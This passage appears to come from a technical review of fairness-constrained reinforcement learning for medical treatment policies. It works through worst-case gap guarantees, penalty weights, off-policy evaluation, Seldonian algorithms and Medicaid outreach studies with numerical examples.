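|---|---|---|
| Group X | 7.0 ± 0.1 | 9.0 ± 0.3 |
| Group Y | 6.8 ± 0.1 | 8.2 ± 0.3 |

Under the starting policy, X's high estimate is 0.9 × 7.1 + 0.1 × 9.3 = 7.32 and Y's low estimate is 0.9 × 6.7 + 0.1 × 7.9 = 6.82, so the worst-case gap is 0.50. If the known gap ε₀ is 0.26, the threshold in step 3 is 0.63. The worst-case gap is below this threshold, so the program can search for a better policy.

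Intensive treatment for everyone has an estimated gap of 0.8, which is within the limit of 1. But its worst-case gap is 9.3 − 7.9 = 1.4, so the program rejects it. The best policy it can accept gives intensive treatment to all of group Y and 82% of group X, which lowers X's high estimate to 8.9 and the worst-case gap to exactly 1.

Both groups do much better than under the starting policy, but group X can expect 8.64 QALYs rather than 9.0. Once the program has nine times as many results for intensive treatment, the margin falls to 0.1 and the worst-case gap to 1.0. If the estimates haven't changed, everybody can then have intensive treatment. Until then, some patients in group X get worse care only because the estimates of how the groups compare are still too uncertain.

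### What the guarantee costs

Satija and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no episode uses a policy that breaks the limit. They also bound the regret, which is the total return lost over K episodes compared with always using the best fair policy. Leaving out slowly growing factors, the bound is

$$\frac{H^3}{\eta}\sqrt{|Z|^3|S|^3|A|K} \;+\; \frac{H^5|Z|^5|S|^3|A|}{\min(\eta,\eta^2)}, \qquad \eta=\varepsilon-\varepsilon_0,$$

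where |A| is the number of treatments. The part that depends on K grows with its square root. With 100 times as many patients, the total loss is therefore about ten times as large, and the average loss per patient falls to a tenth.

More groups make learning slower. Going from two groups to six multiplies the bound's square-root term by about 5, and the rest of the bound, which covers the time spent on the starting policy, by 243. Limiting outcome gaps between individual patients would make every patient a separate group. Even if the computation were possible, the program would need data on many courses of treatment for each patient, which only a simulation can provide.

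The margins are also very wide. With two groups, ten health conditions, 21 treatments, ten years and δ = 0.1, the formula requires nearly three billion observations of every treatment in every condition, year and group to limit the two margins together to half a QALY of the tolerance. The formula is for the worst case, and far fewer observations might be enough in practice, but the proof covers only the full margins.

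With the full margins, Satija and colleagues' program would have needed millions of episodes before it left the starting policy, so they multiplied the uncertainty term by 0.0003 in one experiment and 0.0005 in another. Their results therefore come from a much less cautious program than the one in the theorem.

In one experiment, a swimmer moves between seven positions in a river and earns the most at the far end. One group swims in less predictable water than the other. Without a constraint, the best returns are 0.42 for the group in less predictable water and 3.19 for the other group. The limit on the gap between them, ε, is 1.1. Over 20,000 episodes, the constrained program broke this limit three times, all when it first left the starting policy. A program that used its estimates without a margin for error broke it about 2,500 times.

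The group in rough water can earn at most 0.42, so the limit holds the other group to at most 1.52, less than half of what it could otherwise earn. This is levelling down again, and learning can't avoid it. Satija and colleagues also helped the learner by using the true dynamics to construct its fair starting policy.

In their lending experiment, the constraint reduced the return much less. Applicants ask for loans over five rounds, and a refusal can damage the credit of the disadvantaged group. Compared with the most profitable policy, the best policy within the limit cut the gap in approved loans by 80% and lowered the bank's return from 13.64 to 13.58, or about 0.4%. The program could start from a policy of granting every loan, which treats both groups equally by this measure.

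A program that starts without a fair policy risks making unfair decisions at first. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* allows for this risk by using a limit that starts loose and tightens as data accumulate. The limit applies at each step to the difference between groups in how often they receive a favourable decision.

### Small steps for neural networks

With very many states, a program can't list the policies that meet the limit. Satija and colleagues' deep-learning versions change one group's policy at a time, and only slightly, so that data from the current policy can still predict the effect. If group i's policy changes from π_k to π, the new gap is approximately

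$$J_i(\pi_k)-J_j+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[A_i(s,a)].$$

The advantage, A_i, is how much better a treatment is than the current policy's average in the same state. The expectation is over the states that patients visit under the current policy and the treatments that the new policy would choose in those states.

Suppose group i is 0.40 QALYs ahead, γ is 0.97 and ε is 0.45. An update with an average advantage of 0.002 would add 0.002/0.03 = 0.067 QALYs and take the gap to 0.467, so the program must reject it. An update with an average advantage of 0.0015 would take the gap exactly to the limit of 0.45.

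This prediction becomes less reliable as the new policy moves away from the old one, because patients start to visit different states. A limit on the size of the change, called a trust region, keeps the error small. One version of the algorithm, FOC-PPO, calculates the best new treatment probabilities within these limits and then, in the projection step, trains the network to match them as closely as it can. The match may not be exact, so the guarantee is only approximate.

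Satija and colleagues tested the method on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The three groups were the ordinary robot, one with feet twice as large and one with ten times the friction. When the limit on the outcome gap between groups was 10,000, too loose to matter, both fair versions did nearly as well as the standard algorithm, PPO. When the limit was 1,000, PPO exceeded it by the end, while both fair versions stayed within it throughout training.

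In a maze task that limited the outcome gap to 0.5, small robots could take a shortcut too narrow for robots five times their size. Even the random starting policy was unfair, because small robots found the goal sooner by chance. With both fair versions, the gap started well above the limit and later fell within it.

They did so partly by delaying the small robots' progress until the large ones had learned to reach the goal. A method that updates one group at a time naturally does this. If group A is at 8, group B is at 7 and the gap can be at most 1, no update can improve A until B improves. In a hospital, doctors would withhold a better treatment from one group while they looked for one that worked for the other group.

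### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

Satija and colleagues' other deep-learning version, Lagrangian-PPO, subtracts a penalty for the gap, as Chen and Marrero do, but changes the penalty weight during training. For a gap in one direction, the rule is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,(\text{gap}-\varepsilon),$$

with λ kept between 0 and a maximum. While the gap exceeds ε, λ rises and the penalty becomes more important. Once the gap is smaller than ε, λ falls. A separate weight handles gaps in the other direction. Satija and colleagues start the weights at 0, with a step size α of 0.01 and a maximum of 1,000, and use the same rule to set the weights in FOC-PPO.

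In the earlier example of two groups that share no resources, the best policy's returns jump from 10 and 6 to 7 and 6 as the weight passes 0.5, so no fixed weight reliably produces a gap of 2.

With ε = 2 and α = 0.01, the adjustable weight rises by 0.02 per round while the gap is 4, and passes 0.5 after about 25 rounds. The best policy then has a gap of 1, and the weight falls by 0.01 per round until the best policy has a gap of 4 again. If each round finds the best policy for the current weight, there is about one round with a gap of 4 for every two with a gap of 1. The average gap is therefore 2 and group A's average return is 8, which is the correct result for this tolerance.

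But a third of the rounds break the limit, and stopping after any one round gives a policy with a gap of either 4 or 1. Real training takes smaller steps, so the gap may swing less. Song and colleagues note that methods of this kind satisfy the constraint only after the policy converges, and Satija and colleagues say that bounding the worst violation remains an open question for Lagrangian methods.

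A hospital using the fixed λ of the hypertension studies would have to train a new network for every weight it tried. If it uses the adjustable weight, the hospital sets the limit in QALYs and the program searches for the weight in a single run.

A weight that keeps rising suggests that the limit is impossible or that the program can't find a policy that meets it. If ε were 0.5 in the example, no policy could meet the limit, because the smallest possible gap is 1. The weight would keep rising by 0.005 per round, and holding group A at 7 QALYs would still not meet the limit.

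### Making groups look alike to the network

Chi and colleagues try to remove a cause of the gap instead of limiting its size. Following their theorem, they train the network to make the states the two groups visit look alike.

Each group has its own feature extractor, a small network that turns a person's state into a list of numbers. Both extractors feed a shared network, which estimates the return from each possible action. Training alternates between improving those estimates and reducing the distance between the two groups' features. The second step changes only the extractor of the group that is doing better, to avoid harming the other.

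Chi and colleagues tested this on film and book recommendations, using about a million ratings for each. They grouped simulated users by sex or age, and the program recommended 32 items to each user, trying to maximise the ratings. They compared two measures of distance and averaged the results of five runs. Aligning the features more often narrowed the gap but also lowered overall returns. The frequency of alignment therefore works much like a penalty weight, and the method offers no way to specify a gap in advance.

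Making patients' features alike also doesn't make their circumstances alike. Suppose that the extractor for a healthier group gave a patient with an upper blood pressure of 120 the same features as a patient in the other group with 150. The network would have to choose the same drugs for both, so the healthier patient might get drugs that they didn't need. Losing information about the better-off group in this way could explain some of the loss in return, though Chi and colleagues' results don't show how much it contributed to the narrowing of the gap.

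### Several outcomes at once

A hospital may care about more than one outcome, such as QALYs and days in hospital, and a policy with a small gap in one can have a large gap in the other. Song and colleagues extend Satija and colleagues' method to several tasks with the same dynamics but different rewards. The program accepts a policy only if its worst-case gap is within ε for every task.

A further version of the river experiment added a task that rewarded swimming past the third position. The two tasks are closely related, since both reward swimming in the same direction, but a program that constrained only the original task far exceeded the limit on the new one.

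They also trained pairs of simulated robots to run forwards and backwards. They compared their method with the earlier deep-learning method, switching its one constraint back and forth between the tasks. Constraining both tasks at once reduced the largest fairness violation in each of the six pairs, by between 17% and 58%. For the ordinary Half-Cheetah and one with large feet, it was 166 instead of 392. None of these violations reached zero, so the deep-learning version doesn't seem to enforce its limits strictly. Some of the paired "groups" had little in common, such as a one-legged hopper and a humanoid.

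### Many overlapping groups

Patients belong to several groups at once. With ten yes-or-no attributes, such as sex, diabetes and smoking, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and a method that compares every pair of groups soon becomes impractical. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, replace the gap limit with a minimum return α for every group:

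$$\max\ \mathbb{E}[V^{\text{total}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[V^g]\ge\alpha \ \text{ for every group } g.$$

Maximizing the lowest return among the groups is at least as good for every group as making all returns equal. If some policy gives every group a return of 6, the policy with the highest minimum gives every group at least 6 and may give some groups more.

The FairFictRL algorithm works like a repeated game between a learner and a regulator. The regulator finds the group furthest below its minimum and puts extra weight on that group's rewards. The learner then solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the new weights. Each side responds to the average of the other's past choices, and the final result is a random choice among all the policies the learner has produced. The regulator only has to find the worst-off group in each round, which can be much quicker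 than checking every group.

Eaton and colleagues tested FairFictRL on a small network in which a traveller moves from point to point. The points fall into three groups by number of connections, and each visit earns the point's group 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Without a constraint, the traveller goes to a point worth 0.3 and stays there. When each group had to earn at least 0.04 per step, all three reached that minimum after a few rounds.

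When Eaton and colleagues raised the minimum further, total reward fell and the three groups' rewards moved closer together until they were equal. Ignoring travel time gives a rough estimate of the loss. A minimum of 0.04 would require 40% of visits to go to the group worth 0.1 and 20% to the group worth 0.2, reducing total reward from 0.30 to 0.20 per step. The highest minimum that all three groups could reach is about 0.055, with a total of about 0.16.

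These three groups don't overlap, so the experiment doesn't test how the method handles overlapping groups, which is what Eaton and colleagues designed it to do. In medicine, a lack of data would probably be a bigger problem than the computation. If Basu and colleagues' 3,175 Medicaid patients were spread evenly over 1,024 groups, each group would have about three patients.

A group's return, V^g, counts all the reward that goes to the group, so it is small for a small group even if every member does well. If 2% of patients belong to a group and each can expect 9 QALYs, V^g is 0.18. A hospital would have to set each group's minimum in proportion to the group's size, which the method allows. But for this group, an error of 0.01 in V^g would mean an error of half a QALY per member.

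The lottery over policies can also meet a group's minimum on average while including some policies that treat the group very badly. Eaton and colleagues suggest penalising shortfalls without giving credit for surpluses. However, their revised constraint still applies to the average over the lottery, and they note that it accepts the same lotteries as before. The danger is smaller if the hospital draws a policy separately for each patient rather than one for everybody.

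### What a clinic would need

A hospital would naturally start from current clinical guidelines. In Chen and Marrero's 2025 simulation, the guidelines left the healthiest and sickest clusters 1.58 QALYs apart, so Satija and colleagues' method could start from them only if the limit ε were above 1.58. At ε = 2, the margin for learning, η, would be 0.42. Tightening ε to 1.68 would cut η to 0.10, which would make the square-root part of the regret bound about four times as large and the rest about 18 times as large. The hospital would also have to know the guidelines' gap among its own patients, which it could learn only from their records.

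Learning on patients also requires permission to explore. In the invented example, one patient in ten was randomly assigned intensive treatment so the program could learn about it. Doctors randomise treatments in clinical trials, but a program that needs data on every treatment in every state would have to try some that no ethics committee should approve, such as five drugs for someone with low blood pressure. The hospital could remove those options in advance, as Garcia and colleagues do in their model.

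Time is another obstacle. If the return covers ten years, a hospital that waits for complete results can update its policy only once every ten years. It could instead learn the yearly probabilities of strokes and heart attacks and update every year, but these events are rare. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, 10,000 patients would have only about 50 events a year, spread over all the treatments and groups.

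The deep-learning versions need a simulator. The maze task alone ran for four million steps, which would be four million patient-years at one step per year of treatment. Chi and colleagues' method also learned from simulated users, whose responses came from past ratings.

A guarantee against violations during learning matters much less when training takes place in a simulator, because an unfair policy harms nobody until a doctor uses it. Satija and colleagues' cautious margins are therefore mostly unnecessary in the hypertension studies, but the self-adjusting penalty weight would be easy to use there.

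The simulator then has to predict the gap correctly. When Satija and colleagues tested their trained robots in ten copies of the same environment with different random seeds, the fair versions no longer met the strictest limit perfectly, although they did far better than PPO. Real patients will differ from a simulation much more than those copies differed from each other. If the simulator's estimate of each group's return could be off by 0.2 QALYs, the gap could be off by 0.4, so a hospital that wanted a gap of at most 0.5 would have to train to a limit of 0.1. If each estimate could be off by 0.3, even a simulated gap of zero wouldn't guarantee a real gap of at most 0.5.

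## Checking the gap on patient records

A policy that meets the limit in a simulator may still break it among a hospital's own patients. Outcomes from real patients could show whether it does, but each patient receives only one course of treatment. If a man took two drugs for ten years, nobody can observe how he would have fared on three. In most cases no doctor has used the new policy, so no patient's record shows its results.

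### Estimating a policy that nobody has followed

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new treatment policy would perform, using records of patients whose doctors didn't follow it. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) calls this problem critical in medicine because researchers usually can't try an untested policy on patients.

Suppose a hospital has records of 100 similar patients. Doctors gave 80 of them standard treatment and 20 intensive treatment, and the new policy would give everyone intensive treatment.

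Importance weighting uses the patients whose treatment matches the new policy, and counts each of them more heavily the rarer that treatment was. The doctors chose intensive treatment 20% of the time, so each of the 20 patients counts five times. If they averaged 9 QALYs, the estimate for all 100 patients is 9. Over a course of T years, a patient's weight is a product of yearly ratios:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

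Here π is the new policy and π_b is the behaviour policy, which describes how the doctors chose treatments. Researchers usually have to estimate π_b from the same records, and any error in the estimate carries over to the weights.

Fitted Q evaluation instead uses a model, Q(s,a), to predict the return of a patient who gets treatment a in state s and then follows the new policy. The program starts with a rough guess, adds each recorded year's reward to the discounted prediction for the next state, refits the model to these sums, and repeats. The method uses every patient's record, but where few patients received a treatment, the prediction is mostly extrapolation.

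A doubly robust estimate combines the two methods. Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, give its form for a single decision, which comes to

$$\hat V = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat r(x_i,\pi) + \frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid x_i)}\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big],$$

where x_i is patient i's record, r_i the observed outcome and r̂ the model's prediction. Suppose the model predicts 8.5 QALYs for intensive treatment, and the 20 patients who had it did 0.5 better than that. Each counts five times, so the correction is 20 × 5 × 0.5/100 = 0.5 and the estimate is again 9.

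The name comes from the estimate being right on average if either the model or the weights are right. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) describes this approach as particularly relevant to observational data for that reason. But a hospital can't be sure that either the model or the weights are right. Every method also needs some patients of each kind who received the treatment the new policy would choose.

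### How many patients a gap requires

Suppose that lifetime returns vary within each group with a standard deviation of 8 QALYs, an illustrative figure. If n patients in each of two groups had actually followed the policy, the 95% margin of error on the gap would be

$$1.96 \times 8 \times \sqrt{2/n}.$$

With 1,000 patients per group, the margin of error is about ±0.7 QALYs. If the observed gap is 0.4, the true gap could be as large as 1.1, or it could be 0.3 in the other direction. Reducing the margin to ±0.1 requires about 49,000 patients per group, because a margin one-seventh the size requires 49 times as many patients.

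Those figures assume that everybody followed the policy. If doctors' choices match the new policy 80% of the time, independently each year, only 11% of patients are treated as the policy recommends for all ten years. A group of 1,000 then contains about 107 usable patients, and the margin on a gap between two such groups grows to ±2.1 QALYs. If doctors agree with the policy only 70% of the time for one of the groups, that group has about 28 usable patients, and the margin is ±3.3. The group whose care the policy would change most therefore has the fewest usable records.

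Fitted Q evaluation avoids some of this loss because a patient who follows the policy for three years still contributes three years of data, but the result depends on the model.

A within-group constraint is even harder to check, because it compares individuals. Researchers can estimate a patient's expected return from one observed life only to within about 16 QALYs, so they can't tell from records who is best-off or worst-off. They can compare the averages of recognisable subgroups within a risk group, such as smokers and non-smokers, but chance would again exaggerate the widest gap. Among ten subgroups of 1,000 patients each, that gap would typically be about 0.8 QALYs even if all the patients had the same expected return.

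### Errors that more records cannot remove

All of these estimates assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. Suppose that half of the patients in each of two groups are frail, but the records don't mention frailty. With intensive treatment, robust patients can expect 11 QALYs and frail patients 7, so each group would average 9 if all its patients were treated intensively.

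In group A, doctors chose treatments without regard to frailty, and their intensively treated patients averaged 9 QALYs. In group B, doctors gave intensive treatment to 80% of frail patients and 20% of robust ones, so the patients who had it were mostly frail and averaged 7.8. An analyst would find a gap of 1.2 QALYs where none exists, because doctors chose differently in the two groups. If doctors in both groups had chosen as they did in group B, both estimates would be too low by the same amount and the gap would be correct.

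Hidden causes of this kind are hard to rule out. *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, the sepsis study, leaves open whether a difference in treatment comes from ethnicity or another clinical feature.

Hospitals may also record outcomes less completely for some patients. Suppose 10% of patients in each of two groups have a stroke, but the records contain nine out of ten strokes in the first group and only six out of ten in the second, perhaps because patients in the second group more often go to other hospitals. The second group's stroke rate then appears to be a third lower. Collecting more records of the same kind would not correct this error and would make the analyst more confident in the false result.

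Patients can also be counted in the wrong group. *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* counts patients of unknown sex as men, and reports averages of −0.195 for men and −0.184 for women. If a tenth of the patients counted as men were of unknown sex and averaged about −0.29, the known men would have the same average as the women.

### Programs that can decline to answer

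Given so much uncertainty, a program could return a policy only when the data support its fairness. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), call such programs Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where a(D) is the policy that algorithm a returns from data D, g measures undesirable behaviour, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. For a gap limit, g would be the gap minus ε.

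The usual design splits the records in two. The program uses one part to choose a promising policy and the other to calculate a high-confidence upper bound on g. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The bound has to come from records that weren't used to choose the policy, because a policy chosen for its small gap in some records tends to look fairer in those records than it is.

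This test requires many patients. With the same standard deviation of 8 QALYs, a limit of 0.5 and 95% confidence, a policy whose true gap is 0.2 would pass about half the time with 3,850 patients per group in the second part. A policy whose true gap is 0.4 would need about 34,600 per group to pass as often. These figures assume that average returns follow a bell curve, which is nearly true in large samples. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian". A strict version that assumed only that returns lie between 0 and 33.3 QALYs would need about 37,000 patients per group for the true gap of 0.2.

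Thomas and colleagues found a similar difference in an invented hiring problem, where a program predicted applicants' aptitude and had to keep the average errors for two groups within 0.1 of each other. The strict version needed about 300,000 applicants to return a solution more than half the time, while the approximate version needed about 10,000.

Their medical example concerns type 1 diabetes. They used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials, and focused on one simulated adult. A formula with two adjustable numbers sets the insulin dose before each meal. The program chose from 27 ranges for these numbers, and could change the treatment only if there was 95% confidence that low blood sugar, which can be fatal, would not become more common.

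In 200 trials for each amount of data, the quasi-Seldonian program never made low blood sugar more common. A program without the safety test often did when it had little data, even though its reward also penalised low blood sugar. With about five months of daily records, the quasi-Seldonian program always found a new treatment that passed the safety test.

Thomas and colleagues then required that time spent with *high* blood sugar not increase. None of the 27 options could meet this requirement and also improve the expected return, and the program found no solution in any trial.

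This constraint compares a patient's new treatment with the same patient's old one, so it doesn't limit gaps between patients. The data were also unusually good, because every day gave a complete outcome and the random variation in dose settings was known exactly. A patient with high blood pressure provides only one complete outcome per lifetime, and the records may not contain the doctor's reasons for choosing a treatment.

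If a program finds no solution, the hospital presumably keeps its current treatment, which may be no fairer and may be worse for every group, as the clinical guidelines were in Chen and Marrero's 2025 results.

### Group gaps in one-off decisions

RobinHood, which Metevier and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies the Seldonian idea to offline contextual bandits, which are problems with a single decision per person where the program learns from past decisions and their results. RobinHood calculates a high-confidence upper bound on the unfairness of a candidate policy. The search maximises reward if the bound is low enough and otherwise concentrates on lowering it. RobinHood can also return no solution.

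*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that gives up the confidence guarantee so that it can handle larger data sets. It limits the difference between two groups' average rewards, estimates this difference with the doubly robust method, and adjusts the penalty weights automatically during training. A hospital could set the limit to the gap under existing care, so that the new policy would not be allowed to widen it.

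They tested the method on 320,120 records of reminders to collect a prescription. The program chose among 12 possible times to send the message. The table gives the share of patients who responded:

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing records | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Learned policy, no constraint | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Learned policy, gap limited | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Here the unconstrained policy improved results for both sexes but widened the gap between them, which the studies of Medicaid and opioid patients did not show. The limit returned the gap to its original size. With the limit, men gained two percentage points and women lost one compared with the unconstrained policy.

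Men and women don't compete for message times, and the program had access to each patient's sex. The men's gain therefore suggests that the unconstrained training had not reached the best policy for men, as in the hypertension studies.

The rates for the learned policies are presumably estimates, since Guo and colleagues don't report sending any messages at the new times. They treat the old sending times as nearly random because each message went out as soon as the medicine was ready. But when it was ready may depend on the medicine, or on when the patient saw a doctor. If patients collect urgent prescriptions promptly, and those prescriptions tend to be ready in the afternoon, afternoon messages will look more effective than they are.

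Guo and colleagues also turned three public data sets into bandit problems, with a reward of 1 when the program chose the correct label for a person. Because these data include everyone's correct label, they could check a new policy's real results without off-policy evaluation. On income data, ordinary training widened the gap between men and women from 0.003 to 0.165. With a limit of 0.07, their method reduced the gap to about 0.06 and lost almost no average reward.

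Across the 15 main comparisons, the average gap exceeded the limit six times under Guo and colleagues' method and five times under RobinHood, despite RobinHood's guarantee. Chance may explain some of this. The drug-use data set left only about 560 people for testing, so a single measurement of the gap could easily be off by 0.08, while the strictest limit was 0.03. But RobinHood still averaged gaps of 0.083 and 0.095 against a limit of 0.07 on the income data, which left about 14,600 people for testing.

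On the drug-use data, RobinHood earned rewards of only 0.12 to 0.20 at the limit of 0.03. Guessing at random among the four labels earns about 0.25, with gaps of 0.006 by education and 0.021 by sex. A random policy would have met the limit with a higher reward, so RobinHood's low rewards came from its search and not from the limit itself. At a limit of 0.05, its rewards rose to between 0.45 and 0.52, and it earned more than Guo and colleagues' method in the comparison by sex.

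### Outreach to Medicaid patients

*Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses records from an outreach programme run by the company Waymark, which all seven authors list as an affiliation. The study also circulated under a title ending in "Medicaid Care Management". Each week, staff choose between nine actions, such as a phone call, a home visit or waiting. The reward is negative after an adverse event, such as an acute health crisis, and zero otherwise.

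The method predicts each patient's risk of harm and sets a separate risk threshold for each group. In one mode, the thresholds equalise coverage, the share of situations in each group that count as safe. In the other, they cap the rate of harm in those situations. The program then learns to imitate what staff did in the safe situations. Neither mode limits the difference in returns, so a group could have equal coverage and still fare much worse.

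The coverage mode worked as designed, counting 87.5% to 88.1% of situations as safe in every racial group. The harm cap had almost no effect because it allowed a harm rate of roughly 3%, two percentage points above that of a baseline safe set, and the rate was below 2% even with nearly every situation included. With this cap, the method therefore counted at least 99.6% of situations in each group as safe.

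Basu and colleagues give these doubly robust estimates of the learned policy's value, where numbers nearer zero are better:

| Group | Patients | Estimated value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 99 | −0.156 | −0.224 to −0.103 |
| Black | 430 | −0.123 | −0.153 to −0.095 |
| Hispanic | 111 | −0.199 | −0.273 to −0.130 |
| Other | 647 | −0.206 | −0.235 to −0.180 |
| White | 713 | −0.127 | −0.151 to −0.107 |

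The intervals for Asian and Hispanic patients are wide enough to overlap with every other group's. The gap between Asian and white patients is 0.029, with a margin of about ±0.064, so the study can't show which of the two groups fares better. The whole interval for "other" patients is below those for Black and white patients, although Basu and colleagues conclude that the estimates overlap across groups. The p-values beside these estimates, all above 0.9, come from comparing two training methods within each group, so they don't test for gaps between groups.

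*Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* reports much narrower intervals, such as −0.206 to −0.192 for 12,843 Asian patients. However, it describes these numbers as episodic returns, which Basu and colleagues define in their study as the sum of observed rewards. If both papers use the term the same way, the racial gaps in these numbers reflect how patients fared under existing care, not under the learned policy.

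The value estimates also barely distinguish one policy from another. On fitted Q evaluation, the fair policy scored −0.165941 and plain imitation of the staff scored −0.165938. This is partly because the fair policy is itself a form of imitation. The model behind the estimates is also very simple. It adds a fixed amount for each action to a prediction based on the patient's state, so it can't represent an action, such as a home visit, that helps one group more than another. The doubly robust correction can repair this only as far as each group's own records allow.

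A more flexible neural network gave values from −4.3 to +4.2. Six of the nine were above zero, which cannot be right because no reward in these data is positive. The network reportedly trained for less than half a second, so it may have learned too little. Basu and colleagues treat its results as a sensitivity check and rely on the simpler estimates.

### Testing a constrained policy on patients

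None of these studies treated patients under a policy that limits the return gap and then followed them. A trial could randomly assign patients in each of two groups to a constrained or an unconstrained policy, then compare the gap between the groups under each policy. Randomisation would keep hidden causes of treatment choice from biasing the comparison, but uneven recording of outcomes could still distort the result.

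Such a trial has to compare the gap under each of two policies, so it needs more patients than a trial that measures one gap. With a standard deviation of 8 QALYs, estimating the change in the gap to within 0.7 QALYs would take about 2,000 patients from each group under each policy, or 8,000 in total. Lifetime returns would also take decades to observe. A shorter trial could count strokes and heart attacks over five years, but it would need a model to convert them into QALYs.
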